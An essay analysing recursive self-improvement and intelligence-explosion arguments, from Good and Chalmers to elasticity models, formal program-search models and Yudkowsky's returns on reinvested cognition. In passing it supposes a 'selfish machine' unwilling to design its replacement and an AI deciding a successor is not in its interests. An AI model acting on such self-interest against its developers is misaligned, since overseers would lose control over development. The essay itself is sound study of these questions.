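# What quantity feeds back on itself in the recursive self-improvement of AI

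## Good's argument and the meanings of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to making the next ones. Writers on computing have discussed it since at least the 1950s, mostly because machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time if each system speeds up the work on the next. This event is now called an "intelligence explosion". For decades the subject was speculative. In 2026 several leading AI companies published figures on how much of their own research their models carry out, and the term "recursive self-improvement" spread into newspapers and company announcements, where people use it to mean quite different things.

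All of these meanings of recursive self-improvement involve some kind of feedback loop, in which a quantity helps produce the next generation of AI systems and increases as a result. Good's classic statement of the argument doesn't specify what that quantity is.

### Good's argument

That statement comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, the copyright year of its volume. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

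Good's reasoning holds fairly well up to the conclusion. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a designer that far surpasses them can presumably build a better one. But the explosion depends on this step repeating, which Good does not spell out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, points out that the second machine has to create a third, the third a fourth, and so on.

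The weak spot in Good's argument is the word "better". His definition says that the machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, but not by how much. He then refers to "better machines" without specifying what they are better at. A successor that translated more fluently or used half the electricity would be a better machine, but it might be no better at designing machines. For the process to repeat, each machine must be better at design than the one before it. An explosion also requires that these gains don't shrink too quickly.

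Suppose someone could score design ability, and the first ultraintelligent machine scored 100 where the best human scored 50. It designs a machine that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine far surpasses people and designs a better one, but the scores never reach 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise roughly this objection to Good's "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*: returns may diminish as ideas get harder to find, or the loop may run into a bottleneck.

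Good had made the argument at least twice before 1965, using a different quantity each time. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and that people could put to work on "an even better machine". The "explosion" in that version is the handover of all the problems of science and technology to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, school it, explain to it how it was built, and then set it to work on plans for a "far more economical and larger machine". Those improvements are in cost and size, which are measurable and distinct from intelligence. A note to the essay explains "explosive" as far faster than anything that had yet happened in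 any science, so the 1962 explosion is in the pace of discovery, whereas the 1965 one is in intelligence.

### What makes the improvement recursive

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Cunningham and colleagues tentatively trace it to a 2001 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It borrows "recursive" from programming, where a recursive procedure is one that calls itself. For example, a recursive program computes the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, then calls itself to compute the factorial of 3, and so on down to 1. These calls do not change or improve the program.

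A program that rewrites itself changes the file that holds its own instructions and then runs the new version, without having to call itself. A system that builds a successor may neither rewrite nor call itself. It helps train a new model while its own code and settings stay the same. Two programs that each improved the other would form a loop even if neither changed its own code.

Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts both routes as recursive self-improvement, and most current writers seem to do the same. In both, the product of one round of improvement carries out the next.

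The 1959 lecture contains a more precise version of that thought. Good defined learning as changing one's procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. "Learning of type II" then means improving the procedure that makes those changes, so the process of improvement itself gets better, which a feedback loop requires. Good did not use this idea in his passage on the explosion several pages later.

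### The definitions in use in 2026

In the broadest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues mention this sense mainly to set it aside, since almost any technology in human history might qualify.

Others reserve the term for AI but require only that AI contribute something, however little, to the improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some AI companies apply the term whenever there is any feedback from AI on model improvement. In the same article, an Associated Press report, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says a process of this kind has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately uses the term this broadly, including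 cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. OpenAI's remark, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems fits the same loose sense.

In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Anthropic had reported "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this process as recursive self-improvement. Someone who read both the Axios article and the essay could easily conclude that Anthropic had changed its mind about the facts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree,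 using phrases such as "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", but does not define the term.

Cunningham and colleagues find the term "recursive self-improvement" too inconsistent to model, so they work with *self-sustaining acceleration* instead. Defining it requires distinguishing a stock from its rate of change. A stock is an amount at a given moment, like the water in a bath, and its rate of change is how fast that amount is rising. If *A* is the stock, *Ȧ* (read "A-dot") is its rate of change.

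The stock in their basic model is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level of capability. One way they measure it is by the computation needed to train a system that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. This computation fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so if *A* was 1 in 2019, it was 700 in 2026.

The growth rate is the rate of change divided by the stock. A gain of 50 in a year is 50 percent growth for a stock of 100 but only 5 percent for a stock of 1,000. Self-sustaining acceleration is a growth rate that rises as the stock rises, with all outside inputs held fixed. Those inputs are held fixed because AI progress might speed up merely from companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips, and that acceleration would not sustain itself.

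### One laboratory under four definitions

A hypothetical laboratory has 200 researchers and a fixed number of chips. Its current model writes the code and runs most of the experiments, while people decide which experiments to run and which results to trust. The laboratory's algorithmic efficiency starts at 100 and rises by 50 in the first year, 61 in the second and 73 in the third, because each new model is more useful to the researchers than the last.

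This is recursive self-improvement under the two loose usages, but not under Favaro and Clark's, because people still set the direction. It is also not self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate drops from 50 percent to 41 percent and then to 35 percent, even though the yearly gains get bigger.

Suppose the laboratory hands all of the researchers' work to its models, and the models do it exactly as well as the people did. The gains are still 50, 61 and 73, so the growth rate falls just as before, even though the process is now fully automatic. Suppose instead that the researchers stay in charge, but each new model helps them so much more than the last that the gains are 50, 92 and 188. The growth rate then rises from 50 percent to 61 and then 78.

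| Imaginary laboratory | Any technology that helps to improve itself | Any AI contribution to AI progress | Full automation | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People direct the work; gains of 50, 61, 73 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Models do everything; gains of 50, 61, 73 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People direct the work; gains of 50, 92, 188 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Full automation can therefore occur without self-sustaining acceleration, and the reverse is also possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good as someone who treated full automation as enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In practice the two may well arrive together, because models that replace people would probably also work faster or more cheaply, which would change the gains. But this further claim about the laboratory needs its own evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish full automation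 from *automatability*, the point at which AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. A laboratory could pass that point and still keep its staff because of regulation or slowness to change.

### Elasticity and the shapes of growth

The gains of 50, 61 and 73 differ from the gains of 50, 92 and 188 because the rate of change responds more strongly to the stock in the second set. Economists measure this responsiveness by *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a rise in *A* from 100 to 101 lifts the yearly gain from 50 to 50.25, one percent more stock has brought half a percent more gain, so the elasticity is about 0.5, as in the first set. If the gain rises to 50.75 instead, the elasticity is about 1.5, as in the second.

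The growth rate is the gain divided by the stock, so it falls when the elasticity is below 1, meaning that a one percent rise in the stock raises the gain by less than one percent. The growth rate stays constant when the elasticity is exactly 1. It rises when the elasticity is above 1, which is the condition Cunningham and colleagues give for self-sustaining acceleration.

If the elasticity is the same at every level of the stock, a single equation covers all the cases:

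*Ȧ = kAʳ*

Here *r* is the elasticity and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. When *r* is 0, the stock does not affect its own growth and gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. When *r* is 1, it gains the same percentage every year and doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. The slowing laboratory, with *r* at one half, falls between these two, and its efficiency rises roughly with the square of the time. When *r* is above 1, the growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total.

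The table below compares three stocks that all start at 1 and double in the first ten years. For the hyperbolic stock, *r* is 2.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | No finite value |

After ten years, nobody could distinguish the three using only their starting and current levels. The hyperbolic stock then doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, doubling infinitely many times before year 20. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for it, a much stricter usage than Good's.

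*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before that, when the process meets a limit that the equation leaves out. A hyperbola may still describe much of the climb, as an exponential describes the early growth of an animal population that later levels off. The elasticity can also change during the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency. AI could double that efficiency once, but no further gains of this kind would remain. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

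The equation works the same way whatever *A* measures, so it does not supply what Good omitted. In several recent models, *A* is the computational efficiency of AI systems. More efficient systems supply more research labour from the same chips, and that labour leads to further efficiency gains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this kind of growth as an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Good, at least by 1965, thought that intelligence itself would grow. *A* could equally be the speed at which AI systems work, their number, or their ability to find improvements to AI systems. These quantities need not rise together, and each would have its own elasticity, so *r* has no value until we specify what *A* measures.

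## When a capacity can amplify itself

Whatever *A* measures, the loop keeps going only if having more of it makes a system sufficiently better at producing more. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) tried to say how much better. His paper gives two versions of Good's argument, one about intelligence and one about any mental capacity that people can compare between systems.

### From one system to the next

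Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The disputed step is from AI+ to AI++.

AI₁ is the first AI+ system, and AI₀ is its creator, which may be human. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ (delta). AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₃ has the same relation to AI₂, and so on. If the sequence never stops, it should eventually reach AI++.

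These definitions don't guarantee that there will be an AI₂. For that, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so according to the thesis, the best system AI₁ can design is more intelligent than the best system AI₀ can design by at least δ. AI₀ designed AI₁, so the best system it can design is at least as intelligent as AI₁. AI₁ can therefore design a system that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃.

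The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters" because a system might be able to design a better one and never do so. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using abilities they have, such as a war, a ban, or an AI+ deciding that a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers defines the term this narrowly because counting everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater would make the argument nearly trivial. If AI₇ tries its best and cannot design anything better than itself, the proportionality thesis is false at that point, and no defeater is involved.

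The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, like the design scores that never reached 120. Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in a 2012 paper, also titled *The Singularity*. He answered McDermott that δ is by definition the same at every step, so McDermott's series is not an example of the sequence. Chalmers is right about the definition, but if real gains shrink as McDermott described, the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers accepts that the thesis is open to question, and writes that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on it and on what kinds of intelligence are possible. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

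### The version without intelligence

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a measure made for people would mean much when applied to machines. The other version of the argument avoids this dispute. It begins with a measure *G*, which assigns each system a positive number for some capacity, with higher numbers for more of it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example.

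*G′* (read "G prime") measures the ability to create systems that have this capacity. *G′(x)* is the highest *G* of any system that system *x* can create. If people score 100 for programming and the best programmer they can build would score 110, then *G* is 100 for people and *G′* is 110.

The proportionality thesis becomes a relation between these two numbers. *G* *strictly tracks* *G′* if, whenever a system *a* has a higher *G* than a system *b*,

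*G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)*

So if one system is 10 percent better at programming than another, the best programmer it can create must be at least 10 percent better than the best the other can create. In terms of elasticity, a one percent increase in *G* must always produce at least a one percent increase in *G′*.

A capacity *G* is self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create a system with more of it than we have and if *G* strictly tracks *G′* from us onwards. "Onwards" covers the systems we create, the systems those systems create, and so on, as long as *G* rises each time.

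*H* is a capacity we care about, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace or being happy. Chalmers thinks that many or most such capacities do not amplify themselves. They would explode only if they rose along with something that does amplify itself, and he needs a weaker relation to describe that link. *G* *loosely tracks* *H* if, for any level of *H*, a high enough *G* guarantees it. *H* can grow much more slowly than *G*, perhaps rising a hundredfold only when *G* has risen a thousandfold, but it cannot have a ceiling. No *G* loosely tracks the share of exam questions that a system answers correctly, because that share stops at 100 percent.

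In Good's argument, intelligence is both *G* and *H*. Separating them lets someone believe that programming ability will explode while doubting that scientific ability will follow.

### The proof in numbers

Suppose again that people score 100 and can create AI₁, which scores 110. In this version δ is a ratio, here 1.1. Strict tracking then means that the best system AI₁ can create scores at least 1.1 times as much as the best system people can create. AI₁ can therefore create AI₂, which scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. AI₂ scores at least 1.1 times as much as AI₁, so it can create a system that scores at least 133.1. After *n* generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which eventually passes any level. *H* eventually passes any level too, because a high enough *G* guarantees any level of *H*.

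If *G* grows 10 percent per generation, it takes 49 generations to rise a hundredfold, because 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If *H* rises a hundredfold only when *G* rises a thousandfold, *H* takes 73 generations to rise that much.

The proof sets no timescale. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because the machines would run on hardware much faster than our brains, but that is an additional premise. If every generation took the same time and brought the same percentage gain, *G* would grow exponentially, which falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Exponential growth can also be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

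Chalmers illustrates how the thesis might fail with gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. From a start of 100, the scores rise to 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and level off at about 121.4. Every system in this series creates a better one, but strict tracking fails at the first step, because AI₁ is 10 percent better than people while the best system it can create is only 5 percent better than the best that people can create.

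The elasticity of *G′* in this example is about one half, which is far from proportionate. Suppose instead that the elasticity is only slightly below 1 and is the same at every level of *G*, and that the first gain is 10 percent. Each later gain, measured in logarithms, is then the previous gain multiplied by the elasticity, so the total is easy to calculate.

| Elasticity of *G′* | Ceiling on *G*, as a multiple of the start | Generations to a hundredfold rise |
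|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | Never |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | Never |
| 0.99 | About 13,800 | 66 |
| 1 | None | 49 |

The thesis does not have to be exactly true for *G* to rise a very long way. With an elasticity of 0.99, *G* has a ceiling but still rises a hundredfold, only 17 generations later than it would if the thesis were exactly true. With an elasticity of 0.95, which many people would call "roughly proportionate", *G* never reaches seven times its starting level. The cut-off for a hundredfold rise is about 0.98, but it depends heavily on the size of the first step. If people could create a system with twice their own *G*, an elasticity of 0.9 would be enough for a roughly thousandfold rise.

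The symbols also show where people disagree. Someone who thinks people cannot build a better programmer than themselves denies that *G′* is higher than *G* for us. Someone who expects the gains to shrink too fast denies strict tracking. Someone who expects superhuman programmers but ordinary scientists denies that programming ability loosely tracks scientific ability. Chalmers takes all these possibilities seriously but thinks a defeater is more likely to stop an explosion, most probably because people or machines either lack the motivation to build the next system or actively prevent it.

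### How far the conditions can be relaxed

Chalmers grants that it is reasonable to doubt that proportionality holds for every possible system and without end, so he offers weaker assumptions. The relation need only hold within some type of system, which he calls φ (phi), as long as systems of this type can create others of the same type. For example, φ could be a family of learning programs. If better learning programs can always create proportionately better ones, it doesn't matter that the relation fails for software copies of human brains. Chalmers thinks that making such copies more accurate would at some point stop making them more intelligent.

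The relation only has to hold for as many generations as the rise takes, which is 49 in the example above.

Weaker conditions on *H* are also possible. *G* might correlate only with *H′*, the ability to create systems that have *H*. Better designers may be no happier than worse ones, but they might be better at designing happy systems, and some of those systems could be offshoots that design nothing themselves. *G* and *H* could also amplify each other. For example, programming ability alone might not be enough to produce much better programmers, but programming and scientific ability together might be.

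These changes make the assumption easier to believe, but restricting it to one type of system also makes it harder to refute. If a critic finds a type for which proportionality fails, that shows only that φ must be another type, and Chalmers does not identify one for which it holds. The limit on generations is more useful to both sides because it replaces a claim about infinitely many generations with one about a definite number.

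The definition of *G′* also has a gap, because it refers to the best system that *x* "has the capacity to create" without saying how much time or computing power *x* may use. A very poor programmer with unlimited time could try every program up to a certain length and find the best one, provided it could recognise it. *G′* would then be the same for poor programmers and good ones, and strict tracking would fail even though all of them could create the best program. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a lot for measuring *G′*.

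### Turing and the average person

Chalmers has little evidence that intelligence meets the condition. He thinks a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs that increase the next generation's capacities by considerably more than 10 percent. As support, he suggests that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance.

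Thorstad replies that this is one observation from one moment in the history of computing. A curve that is steep at one point can flatten later, and the thesis has to hold through many rounds of improvement. The moment also favours Chalmers, since computing was new and the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

Thorstad also objects that the argument supports a thesis about intelligence with an example of a difference in design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer. If so, the example gives no reason to think that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability.

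The version with *G* and *H* avoids this slide because it defines *G′* as the ability to create systems with *G*, without reference to intelligence. But Turing is then no longer evidence. Checking strict tracking requires the value of *G* for two designers and for the best system each can create. If *G* is design ability, then, as Thorstad points out, it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any, which leaves nothing to compare on one side of the inequality. On the other side, it is not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since what Turing designed is a good reason to think it was large.

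The objection that the evidence is local also holds, although it is weaker because proportionality only has to hold for a limited number of generations. Even so, 49 rounds at 10 percent is a lot to infer from a single comparison, and I.J. Good's original argument contains no further evidence. None of this shows that the thesis is false. Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and on the Turing example he seems to me clearly right.

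Chalmers's reply includes a parody that shows why each capacity needs its own evidence. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested replacing Good's machine with a "superteacher", whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument is worded almost the same as Good's, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and suspects that the limits of the human brain would make the gains shrink.

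Thorstad holds that any hypothesis of this kind should begin by specifying its quantity. He examines general intelligence and grants for the sake of argument that the notion makes sense for machines, but he is more skeptical of claims about very large increases in it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks for a notion of intelligence that makes this true, and then for a reason to think that intelligence in that sense brings proportionate design ability. *G* is only a placeholder, so it does not meet this demand. "Programming ability" is more specific, but someone would still have to say how to score it.

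### Wang's exact definition

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wenyi Wang (2018) fills in the placeholder completely for a very simple kind of system. The system has a finite set of programs that can generate other programs from the same set. Each program has a score for its ability to lead to good future programs, and a lower score is better. One program is active at a time. It generates a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate's score is lower. Otherwise the active program generates another.

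The only thing that matters about a program in this model is how likely it is to generate each of the others. Wang gives an example with four programs, of which *p₁* is the best possible:

- *p₂* generates *p₁* 75 percent of the time and *p₃* 25 percent of the time.
- *p₃* generates each of the four programs equally often.
- *p₄* generates *p₂* 58 percent of the time and otherwise a copy of itself.

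The score is the average number of steps the system needs to reach *p₁*, so *p₁* scores 0. From *p₂* the system reaches *p₁* three times in four and otherwise stays at *p₂*, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. From *p₃* it moves to *p₁* a quarter of the time, moves to *p₂* a quarter of the time and stays at *p₃* half the time, so it needs 8/3 steps. From *p₄* it can reach *p₁* only through *p₂*, and it needs about 3.06 steps.

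This looks circular because the scores are numbers of steps, which depend on which candidates the system accepts, which in turn depends on the candidates' scores. Wang avoids this by starting from *p₁* and repeatedly fixing the score of the remaining program closest to *p₁*, and proves that the resulting scores are consistent.

Wang then ran simulations with up to about a million randomly generated programs, starting from one that picks among all the programs at random. The expected number of steps to reach the best program grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. In 100 runs with the largest set, the system always found the best program. Picking at random without handing over control would take about a million attempts on average.

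The quantity that improves in this system has an exact definition, and it improves quickly. But Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores in advance takes longer than going through every program to find the best one, so the search is efficient only if one leaves out the work of calculating them.

The model is also much narrower than Chalmers's argument. Its set of programs is finite and has a best member, so it cannot represent a capacity that rises without limit. The programs' probabilities never change, so they learn nothing from earlier attempts. Wang mentions the proportionality thesis as background but doesn't test it in the simulations. The simulations show that self-improvement can be quick among random lists of probabilities, but real programs may be related to one another quite differently.

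Another exact definition leads to nearly the opposite result. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised machines by the computable ordinals they know, where ordinals are numbers that extend counting past infinity. Suppose one machine designs another, and knows both the new machine's code and that its mathematical claims are true. The designer can use this knowledge to find an ordinal larger than any the new machine knows, so the new machine is less intelligent than its designer. By this measure, *G′* is lower than *G* for any machine working alone, and an explosion cannot start. The result might not apply to two machines that design a third together if each keeps part of the code secret from the other.

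The proof depends on the designer knowing that its creation is truthful. People who train a neural network usually don't know this about it, so the result may have little relevance to them. An exact measure makes proofs possible, but it also has to measure something people care about. Chalmers made a related objection to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that machines of one computational class can never create machines of a higher one. Chalmers replied that this conception of intelligence is too far from the ordinary one to bear on the argument.

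### Measuring the ability to improve

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) addresses the missing limit on time and computing power by defining "recursive gain" in terms of the work an improvement takes. The gain is positive when a system helps build a successor that needs less work to achieve a comparable improvement, or that achieves a bigger one from the same resources and information. On this definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

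If a system needs 1,000 hours of computation to find an improvement and its successor finds a comparable one in 900, there is recursive gain. If the successor needs 1,100 hours, there is none, even if the company has bought enough extra chips that the improvement arrives sooner. Sunehag stresses that progress can speed up in this way while each advance takes more and more work. Unlike Wang's score, the definition doesn't require a finite list of programs or a best program. But deciding which improvements are "comparable" requires a scale.

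In practice, researchers tend to use a measure that is easier to obtain. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents (programs that use a language model to write software) rewrite their own code. It treats higher scores on coding tests as evidence of a greater capacity for self-improvement, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. This applies Good's reasoning about the design of machines to programming. The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects to this kind of inference. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes him as saying that arguments for a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve at it.

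*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), whose first author is again Wenyi Wang, tested the inference. It measured an agent's potential for self-improvement by how well its descendants do, meaning the agents it produces, the agents those produce, and so on. The test scores that two earlier methods used to choose which agent to develop further were poor guides to this potential, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some high-scoring agents had unproductive descendants, while some lower-scoring agents had descendants that improved much more.

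Their own method pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants so far. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. One passes 5 and its two children pass 2 and 3, while another passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 7. The first agent has the higher score of its own, but pooling gives it 10 passes out of 30 against 17 for the second, so the second looks more promising for further development. This pooled estimate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with the agents' long-run potential. On one set of software-engineering tasks, the method also found a better agent than its main rival while using less than half the computing time.

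If coding scores strictly tracked the ability to create good coders, the correlations would be far higher. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since each agent takes a limited number of tests. The agents also share the same language model and differ only in the code around it, so their abilities may differ too little to reveal a relation that holds over larger differences. And Wang and colleagues measured how well the agents' descendants code, not how well those descendants design their own successors. Even so, the scores were a weak guide to which agents would produce better ones, although coding is about as close to designing coding agents as any skill could be.

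## What intelligence contributes to the next generation

Good assumed that a machine's intelligence produces the next machine, but intelligence may be only one of several inputs, because a designer also needs computing power, time and a way to evaluate designs. Intelligence may not even be necessary, since copying and evolution both produce successors without it.

If a successor's ability depends almost entirely on the intelligence of the system that builds it, a rise in general ability means the feedback loop is getting stronger. But if intelligence is one of several inputs, a much more intelligent system may still produce a barely better successor because another input is in short supply.

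### Copying and evolution

Copying a program requires no understanding of it. A simple computer worm can fill a network with copies of itself, and the thousandth copy is no better at anything than the first. In Chalmers's terms, a system that can copy itself has a *G′* at least as high as its *G*, because it can create its equal. Exact copying never raises *G′* above *G*, which an explosion requires.

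Copying with errors is different, provided that something weeds out the worse copies. In evolution by natural selection, offspring vary slightly and the variants that leave more offspring spread. No step requires a designer, yet the process produced the human brain from brains about a third of its size. Intelligence is therefore not necessary for making more intelligent successors, though it may be necessary for making them quickly. The steps from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took very roughly two million years.

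Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses these two steps as evidence of how hard it is to find gains in intelligence. If each gain were far harder to find than the one before, the step to *Homo sapiens* should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus*. It didn't, although evolution was presumably no better at searching by then. Yudkowsky concludes that substantial gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more searching. If so, a search that became more powerful with every gain should speed up.

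He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and discusses two of its problems at length. The first is that what is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer, or the reverse. The second is that any species looking back on its own evolution will see that intelligence emerged, however unlikely that was. A further problem is that selection for intelligence need not have been equally strong over equal periods. If early humans increasingly competed by outwitting one another, selection would have become stronger, and the later gains could have been harder to find even if they took no longer.

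Evolution also lacks the feedback that Good's argument depends on. A clever *Homo erectus* did not design its children's brains, so gains in intelligence did little to improve the process that produced them.

### Returns on reinvested cognition

An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines recursive self-improvement as self-improvement in which a system also improves its ability to improve itself. According to the entry, human progress over the past fifty thousand years was self-improvement but not recursive, because people passed on knowledge and infrastructure while their brains stayed the same.

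That seems too strict. Writing, printing and computers all made people better at discovering things, including further tools, without changing their brains. Yudkowsky's own account is more careful. He grants that the gains from agriculture, science and computers compounded, but stresses that nobody could reinvest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry. An AI system could make the equivalent investments by using its cognitive work to obtain more hardware or improve its algorithms, then reinvesting the additional cognitive work that results. For Yudkowsky, the main question about an intelligence explosion is how large the returns on this reinvestment would be.

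He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* stays above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

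About 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the undelayed neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, so the pace of growth depends heavily on how long each round takes. Fermi could predict when the reaction would sustain itself because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well, so he asks only whether *k* for AI would be below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

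The case for a value below 1 is that many problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. A system that invests *w* units of work then gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. If the system adds this to its 1,000 units and invests the total, the second return is 6.915. Repeating the process with the second return gives a third that is larger by less than 0.00001, so the returns have practically stopped growing. Yudkowsky calls this an intelligence fizzle.

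The case for a value slightly above 1 is that the world economy, in which intelligent people reinvest what they discover, has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, which Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, AI would gradually take over more of the economy's cognitive work and raise the growth rate without any one system getting far ahead of the others. The argument for a value far above 1 combines the evidence from human evolution with the new opportunities for reinvestment.

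Yudkowsky leans towards the explosion. The Alignment Forum entry quotes him as saying that self-improvement should "either flatline or blow up", because a gradual rise would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. In the equation *Ȧ = kAʳ*, that rate corresponds to *r* = 1. The world economy has stayed near *r* = 1 for decades, so a gradual rise is possible, even though it seems to require a narrow range of values.

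The nuclear comparison is also difficult to apply because neutrons are all alike and can simply be counted, whereas Yudkowsky's investments include more computers, faster computers and better algorithms. Using a single *k* for all of these means assuming that they can be added together. A single *k* also doesn't show whether the return on each stays the same as the system improves.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

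Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) includes the other inputs by defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal and would rarely occur by chance. Suppose two programs each find a chip layout so good that only one random layout in a million would match it. If one uses 10 hours of computation and the other 1,000, they have shown the same optimization power, but the first is 100 times as intelligent on this task.

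Under this definition, optimization power equals intelligence multiplied by resources. A process with little intelligence and enormous resources can therefore achieve as much as a more intelligent one with few resources, which is roughly how evolution produced people. A laboratory could likewise make up for a lack of intelligence by buying more chips.

But the definition does not guarantee that this exchange works. Random search needs about twice as many attempts to find a layout that is twice as rare. If optimization power is measured on a logarithmic scale, as it often is, each doubling of resources adds only a fixed amount to it, so the "intelligence" of random search falls as its resources grow. Muehlhauser and Salamon also want intelligence to cover many domains, so a system could become more intelligent by their definition without getting better at designing AI systems, the one domain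 that matters for the loop.

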